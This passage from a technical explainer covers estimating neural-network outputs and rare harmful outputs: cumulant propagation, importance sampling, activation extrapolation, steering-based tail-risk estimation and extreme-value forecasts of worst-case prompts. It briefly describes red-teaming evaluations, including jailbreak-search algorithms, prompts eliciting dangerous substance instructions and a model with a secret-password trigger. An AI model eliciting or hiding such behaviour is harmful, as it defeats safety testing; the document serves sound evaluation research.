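where c₁(i) is the first Hermite coefficient for unit i, and Vᵢⱼ is the covariance of the pre-activations zᵢ and zⱼ. The first term passes on a third-order cumulant that was already there, after multiplying it by the average slope at each unit. The second creates a new one out of covariances, and it does so even when the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian. It contains c₂, which measures how much the function bends and is zero for a straight line.

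The algorithm stops at order K because higher cumulants are small in a wide random network. Each pre-activation is a sum of n activations, each multiplied by a weight with a random sign and a typical size of about 1/√n. Wu and colleagues prove that, for polynomial non-linear functions, the third-order cumulants of the pre-activations shrink at least as fast as 1/n. The covariance of two different units shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n.

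### Units that appear more than once

The algorithm as described so far does not work. The covariance series shows why:

Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) = c₁(i)c₁(j)Vᵢⱼ + ½c₂(i)c₂(j)Vᵢⱼ² + …

In a random network of width 256, the correlation between two different units is typically about 1/16 in magnitude. Each further term contains another factor of the covariance, so for a ReLU with mean-zero pre-activations the second term is only about 2 per cent of the first. But when i and j are the same unit, Vᵢⱼ is the unit's variance, which does not shrink with width. For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian pre-activation, the true output variance is 0.341. The first term alone gives 0.25, which is 27 per cent too low at any width, and the first two terms together give 0.330.

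Wu and colleagues solve this with what they call power cumulants. They treat the square of an activation as a new function of the pre-activation, with Hermite coefficients of its own, and do the same for higher powers. The variance is then E[a²] − E[a]², and both averages can be calculated exactly for a Gaussian pre-activation. A third-order cumulant with a repeated unit becomes

κ[a₁, a₁, a₂] = Cov(a₁², a₂) − 2E[a₁]Cov(a₁, a₂).

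The right-hand side contains only covariances between different units, and a short series approximates these accurately in a wide random network. In the worked example, the right-hand side is −0.1995 + 0.1270 = −0.0725, the value used above.

When K = 2, this gives a version of covariance propagation that computes variances exactly but uses only the first term of the series for the other covariances. Kuang and Lin's formula would also compute those covariances exactly. According to Wu and colleagues, using it would hardly change the error in wide random networks. It matters much more in the worked example, where the two pre-activations have a correlation of −1.

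The second adjustment applies when K is odd. A cumulant in which every unit appears an even number of times, such as a variance or κ[a₁, a₁, a₂, a₂], tends to be larger after a random linear layer than others of the same order, because some of its terms contain only squared weights, which random signs cannot cancel. At order K + 1 these cumulants are still too large to ignore, but the algorithm can track only their sum, called the full trace, because random weights even out the differences between units. For K = 1, it tracks the mean of every unit and a single number for the average variance, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes. An "augmented" version keeps more of the information at order K + 1, which makes it more accurate and somewhat slower.

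Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm without the two adjustments. Its error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and at width 256 the algorithm performed worse than sampling.

### Saving a factor of the width

The third-order cumulants of a layer of width n form an n × n × n table, which has about 17 million entries when n = 256. Multiplying the table by W along each of its three dimensions takes on the order of n⁴ operations.

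The factorized version of the algorithm stores three n × J matrices, A, B and C, instead of the full table. The table's entry for units i, j and k is the sum of A_ic B_jc C_kc over the columns c, averaged over the six orderings of i, j and k. To take the whole table through a linear layer with weight matrix W, the algorithm only has to replace A, B and C with WA, WB and WC, which takes on the order of n²J operations.

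The new cumulants fit this form because the non-linear function builds them from products such as VᵢⱼVᵢₖ. For K = 3, each layer adds 6n columns, so J stays proportional to n and the computation per layer falls from n⁴ to n³ without changing the estimate. But the columns accumulate from layer to layer, so the total computation for L hidden layers grows like n³L², compared with n⁴L for the basic version. Factorizing therefore reduces computation when the network is shallow relative to its width, but increases it otherwise. The same method reduces the computation from n^(K+1) to n^K for every K of 3 or more.

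### The two theorems

When Eric described this work in 2025, the Alignment Research Center had a sketch of a proof and tests in which the method competed with sampling. Wu and colleagues have since published two theorems. Both are about MLPs of width n with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial non-linear functions and standard Gaussian inputs. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the results hold in the limit of large n. The target for the mean squared error of each output, averaged over random networks, is ε², which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

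The first theorem states that the basic algorithm can reach an error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Monte Carlo sampling takes the same time, since it needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. The second theorem states that if ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorized algorithm needs time of order n/ε², a factor of n less. At width 256, sampling needs 65,536 runs to reach an error of 1/n².

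The first theorem guarantees only that the basic algorithm matches sampling, because K must be a whole number. With maximum order K, the error is of order 1/n^K and the basic algorithm takes time n^(K+1). Sampling would need n^K runs, or time n^(K+2), so the basic algorithm is n times faster at this error. But a slightly smaller error requires maximum order K + 1, which raises the basic algorithm's time to n^(K+2), no better than sampling. The factorized algorithm is n times faster than the basic one from K = 3 on, so it is still at least n times faster than sampling just after K increases.

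A mechanistic method that only matched sampling would still be useful to the Alignment Research Center. Eric argues that a method that never does worse than sampling should do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, if it receives an explanation of that structure. The theorems cover only random weights, so they don't test this idea.

The theorems also don't cover the ReLU. A polynomial has only finitely many non-zero Hermite coefficients, so the sums in the proof are finite. For other functions the sums are infinite and may not converge, and the ReLU's coefficients can become arbitrarily large as the variance of a pre-activation approaches zero. Wu and colleagues believe that with more work they could extend both theorems to general non-linear functions. Neither theorem gives the width a network needs before the advantage appears, so that has to come from experiments.

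### Tests against sampling

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using maximum orders from 1 to 4. They averaged the squared error over all the outputs of five random networks. To estimate the true means, they ran each network on 2³⁴ random inputs (about 17 billion), which took far more computation than they allowed any method in the comparison. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations.

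At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. This factor applies equally to the error at a given cost and to the cost of reaching a given error. With four hidden layers the factor was between about 10 and 100. With eight, the factorized algorithms fell behind sampling when K reached 4. (With one hidden layer the method is exact.)

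Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random inputs with points spread more evenly over the input distribution, was between 1 and 10 times better than ordinary sampling. A more careful choice of inputs therefore accounts for little of the algorithms' gain over ordinary sampling. Results for networks with the GELU and with tanh, an S-shaped function, were similar to those for the ReLU. The tanh networks needed random biases because without them every mean output is zero by symmetry, which leaves nothing to estimate.

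The error also fell with width n as predicted. With four hidden layers, it was nearly proportional to 1/n^K once n was large, so doubling the width cut the error by a factor of about 4 for K = 2 and 16 for K = 4. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse.

These comparisons favor the method because the operation counts leave out duplicated work that the program still does. A table of cumulants contains many duplicates, since κ[x₁, x₂, x₃] and κ[x₂, x₁, x₃] are the same number. In running time on Nvidia B200 chips, the algorithms still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but they generally did less well against it than in operation counts. The program spent most of its time on a small fraction of the operations, which it carries out inefficiently. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of the gap, but they have not written it, so for now the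 factor of 1,000 describes what an efficient program could achieve.

Wu and colleagues also applied the algorithm to the probabilities of rare outputs, where its advantage over sampling grew as the outputs became rarer.

### When more terms make the estimate worse

In the worked example, adding the third cumulant brought the estimate to 0.165. The next correction is c₄κ₄/24. The fourth cumulant of |x| − 1 is 0.115 and c₄ is −1.53, so the correction is −0.0073 and the estimate falls to 0.158. This increases the error to about 5 per cent, seven times what it was before.

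The expansion contains another term of almost the same size. The average of the degree-six Hermite polynomial depends on both the sixth cumulant and the square of the third, and the squared part contributes c₆·10κ₃²/720, or +0.0073. Adding it brings the estimate back to 0.165. Including the fifth and sixth cumulants as well gives 0.163.

| Terms included | Estimated mean output | Error |
|---|---|---|
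| Mean and covariance | 0.153 | −8.3% |
| Third cumulant added | 0.165 | −0.7% |
| Fourth cumulant added | 0.158 | −5.1% |
| Square of third cumulant added | 0.165 | −0.7% |
| Fifth and sixth cumulants added | 0.163 | −2.0% |
| True value | 0.167 | |

The best order in which to add the terms depends on the weights. Suppose a pre-activation is the sum of n independent, skewed activations with equal positive weights, scaled so that its variance is 1. Its third cumulant is then of order 1/√n. The square of the third cumulant and the fourth cumulant are both of order 1/n, so a forecaster should include both or neither. If the weights have random signs instead, most of the third cumulant cancels, leaving it of order 1/n. Its square is then of order 1/n² and can be added later.

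The algorithm orders its corrections in the way that suits weights with random signs. At K = 3 it includes corrections from the third and fourth cumulants, but it leaves out the square of the third cumulant until K = 5. This is sensible for the networks it was designed for. In the worked example, however, both weights are +1, and including the fourth cumulant without the squared third makes the estimate worse. Training could easily produce units whose weights mostly have the same sign, and the algorithm would then drop terms as large as those it keeps.

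Even with random weights, the corrections may not keep getting smaller. Wu and colleagues expect the series, stopped at a fixed order, to become more accurate as the network gets wider, but they do not expect the full series to converge at a fixed width. Sampling, by contrast, gets more accurate with more runs at any width.

Depth makes the problem worse, though it does not increase the error of sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture from an informal analysis that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of one run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, with a different constant for each K. In their tests at width 256, the error grew roughly like L^K in the deeper networks. At that rate, doubling the hidden layers from four to eight multiplies the error by 4 when K = 2 and by 16 when K = 4, so the higher orders lose their advantage first.

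This fits the results at eight hidden layers, where going to K = 4 no longer improved accuracy enough to justify the extra computation. If the theorems extend to the ReLU, they imply that the method would beat sampling again in a sufficiently wide network with eight hidden layers. The Alignment Research Center's public contest uses networks of the same depth and width as those tested, so entrants have a reason to look for something better than adding further orders. Wu and colleagues believe that a method whose error does not grow with depth is possible, but they don't yet have one. They list as open problems whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep random networks, or in narrow ones when the required error is very small.

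### Training a network on the estimate

This estimate can replace sampling in training, as Wu's mixture estimate can for small recurrent networks. Fischer and colleagues had already trained small models this way, including on images of handwritten digits, starting from the cumulants of each class of input. Wu and colleagues tried it on distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher was a random MLP of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers.

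The loss was the average squared difference between corresponding outputs A and B of the two networks, which depends only on means, variances and covariances:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

They computed the covariance between the networks by treating teacher and student as one larger network that receives every input twice, and running the algorithm on it with K = 2. They compared this method with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as much computation per step, and ran each method for 256 steps.

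The student learned from the calculated loss, but slightly less efficiently than from samples. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the method has guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Second, the calculated loss has no random error, but its bias can push the weights in the same wrong direction at every step, whereas sampling error differs from batch to batch, so much of it averages out over many steps.

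## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

In the worked example of the last two sections, treating |x| as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gave a mean output only 8 per cent too low. But the same Gaussian greatly underestimates how often |x| is large. If x is a standard Gaussian, |x| exceeds 4 with probability 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The mean of |x| is 0.798 and its standard deviation is 0.603, so 4 is 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian variable is at least that far above its mean with probability 5.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 1,200 times too low.

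| Threshold | True probability | Gaussian estimate | True value divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.00013 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.000063 | 0.000000054 | 1,200 |

The error grows quickly because the tail of a Gaussian depends on the exponential of a squared distance. Apart from slowly changing factors, the true probability shrinks like exp(−t²/2) as the threshold t rises, while the estimate shrinks like exp(−(t − 0.798)²/0.727). At t = 4 the two exponents are −8 and −14.1. Checking the fit only at t = 1, where the estimate is 16 per cent too high, would not reveal that the estimate is far too low at t = 4.

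Even with the right family of distributions, a small error in a parameter can cause a large error in the estimated probability of a rare output. Suppose an output is Gaussian, but its standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than estimated. The chance that it lies more than one estimated standard deviation above the mean is then 18 per cent instead of 16 per cent. The chance that it lies more than five above is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly ten times as high.

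Adding the third cumulant improves the estimate mostly near the middle of the distribution. It changes the estimated probability that |x| exceeds 2 from 0.023 to 0.050, close to the true 0.046. At a threshold of 4, it raises the estimate to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is still 45 times too low.

### Fitting a distribution to the logits

Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to sampled activations or logits and uses its tail to estimate the probability of a rare output. Wu and Hilton tested two versions on their small language models, where the rare output is a chosen token having the highest logit.

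The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, runs the model on random inputs and subtracts the highest logit from the target token's logit on each one. The difference is zero if the target has the highest logit and negative otherwise. The method then fits a Gaussian to these differences and estimates the target's probability as the Gaussian's probability of a value at or above zero. If the differences had mean −20 and standard deviation 4, zero would be five standard deviations above the mean and the estimate would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. In practice Wu and Hilton used an adjustable formula with a similar shape and set its four constants using tokens whose true probabilities they knew.

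Quadratic Logit Decomposition makes a weaker assumption about shape. It works on the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits by a single matrix multiplication:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations. Rescale them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
2. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that would make the target token win. Its direction is d. If the activations were Gaussian, this vector would be the most likely one to produce the target.
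3. Split each recorded activation vector into a part a along d and a remainder b.
4. Treat a and b as independent, and combine every a with every b. This gives n² synthetic activation vectors from n runs.
5. Report the share of synthetic vectors for which the target token wins.

Recombining helps when an extreme output requires both parts to be fairly large. Suppose a and b are independent standard Gaussians, and the model outputs the token when a + b exceeds 6, which happens about 11 times in a million. It will almost certainly not happen in 1,000 runs. But pairing each of the 1,000 values of a from those runs with each of the 1,000 values of b gives a million pairs, and on average about 11 of them sum to more than 6.

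Wu and Hilton used 65,536 runs, which give about 4.3 billion pairs. For any given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so the program can sort the values of a and quickly count how many fall inside that interval instead of checking every pair.

The saving depends on how evenly the two parts influence the output. For a token that the model outputs on one in a billion inputs, equal influence reduces the number of runs needed from about a billion to about 32,000. If b has twice as much influence as a, about 100,000 runs are needed, and if only one part has any influence, there is no saving. Since b has 511 dimensions and a has one, most choices of d would leave nearly all the influence with b, so the method looks for an especially important direction.

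The rescaling guarantees that a and b are uncorrelated, but they may still be dependent. If both tend to be large on the same inputs, as happens when activations share a scale that varies between tokens, recombining breaks up the pairs that matter most. Wu and Hilton found that using many more samples improved the method, but its performance leveled off below that of the importance-sampling methods. They conclude that the independence assumption limits the method.

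### Searching for the inputs that matter

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event common, then corrects for the change of distribution. If p is the original distribution, each input x that produces the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and every other input counts as 0. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability under p.

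To estimate how often a standard Gaussian x exceeds 4, for example, one can draw 1,000 values from a Gaussian centred on 4. About half of them exceed 4, and each of those gets a weight of exp(8 − 4x). The estimate has a typical error of 7 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 7 million draws to be as accurate.

But the same 1,000 values give the wrong answer for |x|. Half of the inputs for which |x| exceeds 4 lie below −4, and the new distribution almost never produces them. The estimate would be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, and nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake. The estimator is unbiased, but that doesn't help here, because it is right on average only if it includes the enormous weights of inputs that are almost never drawn.

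Wu and Hilton built q for language models in two ways. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the input tokens independent but changes their probabilities. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, and multiplies that token's probability by exp(s/T), where s is the estimated effect and T is an adjustable temperature. It then samples from the new distribution, re-estimates the effects and repeats. This works well if the effects of different tokens are roughly additive, but not if, say, the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match.

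Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles such combinations. Its q multiplies the probability of a whole input by exp(M/T), where M is the target's logit on that input. This distribution can't be sampled directly, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their probability under q. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

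### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton tested the four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input, each between 21 and 34 tokens long. These included hexadecimal strings, random English words, Spanish tokens, fragments of Python code that end in a colon, and capital letters after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". The tokens in each input were independent of one another. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four kinds of input and finalised them before testing the other four, and the results were similar for both groups.

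For most combinations of model and input they chose 256 target tokens at random from the range described earlier (10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵), and each method had its budget of about 65,536 runs. They measured error by the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exactly right, 1.4 when it is ten times too high and 6.7 when it is ten times too low. It therefore penalises underestimates, which give false reassurance, more heavily than overestimates. It depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so confusing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁸ gives the same loss as confusing 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁵. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. For each token, they used a curve fitted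 to all the other tokens.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents ordinary sampling, which would almost always return zero at this budget. Gaussian Logit Difference barely improved on the constant guess. Importance sampling did best for every model size. ITGIS was ahead on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to larger models being less like linear functions and more sensitive to combinations of tokens.

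Even the best method was not very accurate. On the four-layer model, the reported squared errors in log probability correspond to estimates that are typically off by a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 9 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 14 for the constant guess. The methods' relative performance also varied with the input. Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat MHIS on Spanish tokens in all three models, but it was hardly better than the constant guess on hexadecimal strings in the four-layer model.

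The fitted curves in this comparison required true probabilities for other tokens, which would not be available for rare outputs of a large model. Importance sampling also used 65,536 runs per token, since it needs a new search for each target, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition used the same 65,536 runs for all 256 tokens. Estimating all of them by importance sampling took about 17 million runs. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would produce a token of probability 10⁻⁵ about 170 times and estimate its probability to within about 8 per cent.

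### Why importance sampling may not be enough

Wu and Hilton remain more interested in activation extrapolation than in the importance sampling methods that outperformed it. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, if a model returned the SHA-256 hash of its input, no feasible search would find an input with a particular hash, but presuming independence would still give an estimate of that hash's probability.

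Another goal is to train models to make dangerous outputs less likely by reducing their estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause dangerous outputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An estimate based on activations could offer something new, because it can be positive and have a useful gradient even when nobody has found such an input.

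Both are reasons to want a better extrapolation method, but they don't show that the present ones work. Activation extrapolation can work only if the sampled activations move at least slightly towards the rare output. If a model changes its behaviour only when the input contains a secret password, and its activations show no trace of this on other inputs, then a distribution fitted to activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs contains no information about the password.

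In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the same experiments, ARC acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, but it did not implement them because it cared more about extrapolation. The table may therefore understate importance sampling's lead. But ARC also notes that both extrapolation methods would work unchanged on inputs whose tokens depend on one another, whereas the importance-sampling methods would need adapting.

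### A threshold on a random network

For a network with random weights, cumulant propagation can estimate the probability of rare outputs without sampling activations. Wu and colleagues tested it on MLPs of width 256 with four hidden layers, the last of which used a threshold function instead of the ReLU. This function returns 1 when the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the probability that the pre-activation exceeds 3. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as many arithmetic operations as 5,695 sampled runs.

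They grouped the results by true probability, in steps of a factor of ten, and divided the typical error in each group by the typical probability. On this measure, always guessing zero has an error of 100 per cent, and ordinary sampling has a larger error than that for probabilities below 1/5,695, or about 2 in 10,000. Cumulant propagation had an error of less than 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times lower than this threshold, around 2 in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times below the threshold, around 2 in 100 million. For even rarer events, no method was much better than guessing zero.

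One alternative used the sampled runs to estimate the mean and variance of the last pre-activation, then assumed it was Gaussian, much as Gaussian Logit Difference does. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights instead gave similar results, so Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from leaving out the third and higher cumulants. Another alternative estimated the third cumulant from the samples as well, and did better than the Gaussian but worse than cumulant propagation.

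Estimating the third cumulant from samples is not accurate enough for rare outputs. By a rough calculation, 5,695 samples from a nearly Gaussian distribution give the standardised third cumulant a typical error of about 0.03. This error hardly affects an estimate of the mean output, but it changes the estimated probability of a 2-in-a-million event by about half. The same sensitivity limits cumulant propagation. At that distance from the mean, a standardised third cumulant of −0.07 would make the corrected probability negative, so higher orders cannot be ignored.

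This is good evidence that calculation can beat sampling on rare events in random networks. Nothing in the experiment tests trained ones.

### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

Developers of larger language models usually want to know about whole answers rather than single tokens. These models choose their tokens at random, so even one fixed prompt has a probability of producing a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated this probability for 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse such requests. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

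Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it chose the most likely token at every step. When Angell and colleagues instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. These counts depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a judge had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, those errors alone would make 63 per cent of requests appear to have produced a harmful answer.

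They use importance sampling over answers instead of inputs. The distribution q comes from an unsafe version of the same model, which they create by steering. They take the model's average activations on one set of examples, such as unsafe ones, subtract its average on another set, such as safe ones, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

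These weights can vary widely because the differences between the two models' probabilities multiply from token to token. If the probabilities differ by 5 per cent at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and by switching to the original model after a set number of tokens, so that later tokens leave the weight unchanged. To choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point, they generate answers under many combinations of settings and pick the combination that makes the harmful answers most likely, counting each answer by its weight. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests and then use them for all.

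With 1,000 answers per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts. Since the comparison values came from 10,000 answers, they can't confirm estimates much below 10⁻⁴. The method uses the model's internal activations to create q, but it doesn't fit a distribution to them. The estimate depends only on the probabilities of the answers.

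Another method, logit path extrapolation, estimates how often a safe model gives harmful answers by mixing its logits with those of an unsafe version. The mixture's logits are α times the safe model's plus 1 − α times the unsafe model's. A forecaster measures the rate of harmful answers at values of α where they are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate against α, and extends the line to α = 1, where the mixture is the safe model. The method uses only the models' outputs.

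For a single choice between two tokens, the logarithm of the odds is exactly linear in α. If the odds of the harmful token are 1 to 1 in the unsafe model and 1 to 1,000 halfway along, they must be 1 to 1,000,000 in the safe model. For whole answers, the relationship may not be linear. The extrapolation can also miss the safe model's most common kind of failure. Suppose the safe model fails in one way with probability 10⁻⁵ and in another with probability 10⁻⁷, but the unsafe model fails almost only in the second way. The mixtures will then fail mostly in the second way, and the extrapolated estimate will be about 100 times too low.

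### Following a score into its tail

When the rare event is an extreme value of a score, a forecaster can approach it gradually. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* with an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They gave the model the start of a story about a rhinoceros and studied the continuation's reading difficulty, measured by a standard index based on word and sentence length, and the probability that the model assigned to the continuation.

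The method multiplies the probability of each continuation by exp(−λφ), where φ is the score and λ is adjustable. Making λ more negative favours higher scores. To sample from the altered distribution, the program cuts the current text, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule like the one in MHIS. It repeats this for a series of values of λ, starting each run where the last one stopped, then combines all the samples to estimate the original distribution.

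With about 400 million generated tokens, Dorman and colleagues could estimate probability densities several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could with the same number. They had no true values for the far tail, so they checked whether their estimates were consistent with each other. Doubling the length of the random walks changed some tail estimates by nearly 100 per cent, and they conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. They studied only outputs. Both scores had strongly non-Gaussian distributions.

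Dorman and colleagues also looked at the texts in the tail. The highest reading levels came from continuations that repeated a syllable, such as "ru", dozens of times, rather than from sophisticated stories. The index counts the repeated syllables as one very long word. The model assigned some of these texts a high probability, because the repetition is likely to continue once it has started. A curve fitted to the reading levels of ordinary stories could not account for this. However, the method needs a score that rises gradually towards the event. For an event that either happens or doesn't, they say that one first has to construct such a score.

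### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A low probability of a harmful answer to one prompt is weak evidence that the probability is low for other prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore also needs to know how the probability varies across the prompts users will send.

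Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger deployment is to produce a dangerous behaviour. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that it produces the behaviour and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score approaches a straight line at high scores. They fit this line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to estimate the highest score in the deployment.

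Suppose that one prompt in 100 has p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so it is multiplied by 2/3. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by the same factor. The worst prompt in 10,000 should have p of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, using prompts that another model wrote to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured p as the probability of one particular harmful text, which a single run of the model gives exactly, even when it is very small. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72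 per cent of the time. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 in deployment, that share rose to 86 per cent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

They compared the line through the ten highest scores with a Gaussian fitted to all the scores, which brings back the problem of |x|. The Gaussian's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the line. Ignoring the ordinary prompts made the forecast better, but it also made the forecast depend on only ten prompts.

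The method uses only output probabilities and assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The behaviours developers care about rarely correspond to one exact text, so Angell and colleagues estimate the probability p of any harmful answer and then apply extreme value theory to the estimates. They report that this accurately predicts average and worst-case harm on new prompts.

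### Choosing a method

Ordinary sampling is the natural choice if the event will occur about 100 times in a feasible number of runs. If the event occurs in none of N runs, its probability is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. The other methods require extra assumptions, so they are worth using only when this bound is too weak.

| Access | Event | Method | Budget and reach in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
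| Weights of a wide random MLP, Gaussian inputs | An output unit exceeds a threshold | Cumulant propagation | As much computation as 5,695 runs; useful to about 10⁻⁸ |
| Weights and gradients, specified inputs | One token, with triggering inputs that a search can find | ITGIS or MHIS | About 65,000 runs per token; 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, typically within a factor of 5 to 8 |
| Last-layer activations, any source of inputs | Many tokens, or triggering inputs too hard to find | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | About 65,000 runs in all; same range, typically within a factor of 9 |
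| Weights, or a model similar to the target but less safe | A harmful answer to one prompt | Importance sampling over answers | 500 to 1,000 answers; about 10⁻⁴ |
| Token probabilities | An extreme value of a gradual score | Tilted sampling of continuations | Hundreds of millions of tokens; order of magnitude only |
| Output probabilities for a sample of prompts | The worst prompt in a larger set | Extreme-value forecast | 100 to 1,000 prompts; up to about 1,000 times as many |

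Someone who can see only a model's answers, not their probabilities, can sample each prompt repeatedly and extrapolate across prompts. But they will record a zero for every prompt where the output's probability is well below one over the number of samples, and zeros can't be used to fit the extreme-value line. A developer with the weights can avoid this problem and can also try importance sampling and activation extrapolation, which fail in different ways. Importance sampling tends to underestimate the probability when it misses some of the dangerous inputs. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find those inputs, so if its estimate is much higher, the developer has reason to search further before trusting the lower one.

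## Putting the distribution over the weights

Every method so far has taken a network's weights as fixed, but Bayesian statisticians treat them as random. Doing this for a finished network makes sense in four situations, even though anyone who has the file can read every weight.

The weights may be hidden or rounded. Suppose a developer publishes a copy of a network with every weight rounded to the nearest 0.01, and a forecaster wants to predict the original's outputs. Each rounding error lies between −0.005 and 0.005 and has a variance of 0.01²/12. If the errors are independent, the pre-activation of a unit that sums 4,096 inputs of size 1 typically differs from the original's by about 0.18.

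A forecaster may also want to predict the outputs of a copy that the developer has not trained yet. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, so a retrained copy will have different weights.

In the third situation, many weight settings fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new inputs. The forecaster knows which weights training found, but has little reason to trust their answers more than those of the other settings.

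To simplify the mathematics, theorists sometimes treat known weights, or the part of them that looks unstructured, as random. The result is an annealed average, which may not hold for the actual network.

### The posterior and the predictive distribution

A Bayesian starts with a prior p(w), a distribution over weight settings chosen before seeing any data. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior over weights:

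p(w|D) = p(D|w)p(w)/p(D).

For a new input x, each weight setting gives its own probability to a label y. The predictive distribution averages these probabilities over the posterior:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

Suppose only three weight settings fit the data. Their posterior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they give the label "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The predictive probability of "cat" is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67. Using only the most probable setting would give 0.9.

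Ordinary training keeps only one setting of the weights. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, points out that minimising a standard loss with a penalty on large weights finds the peak of a posterior, and that using those weights alone amounts to assuming that all the probability lies there. This assumption does little harm if the posterior is narrow. Wilson argues that it is wide for neural networks, citing Garipov and colleagues, who found long valleys of weight settings with almost the same training loss but meaningfully different predictions on test data.

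### Two uncertainties about one answer

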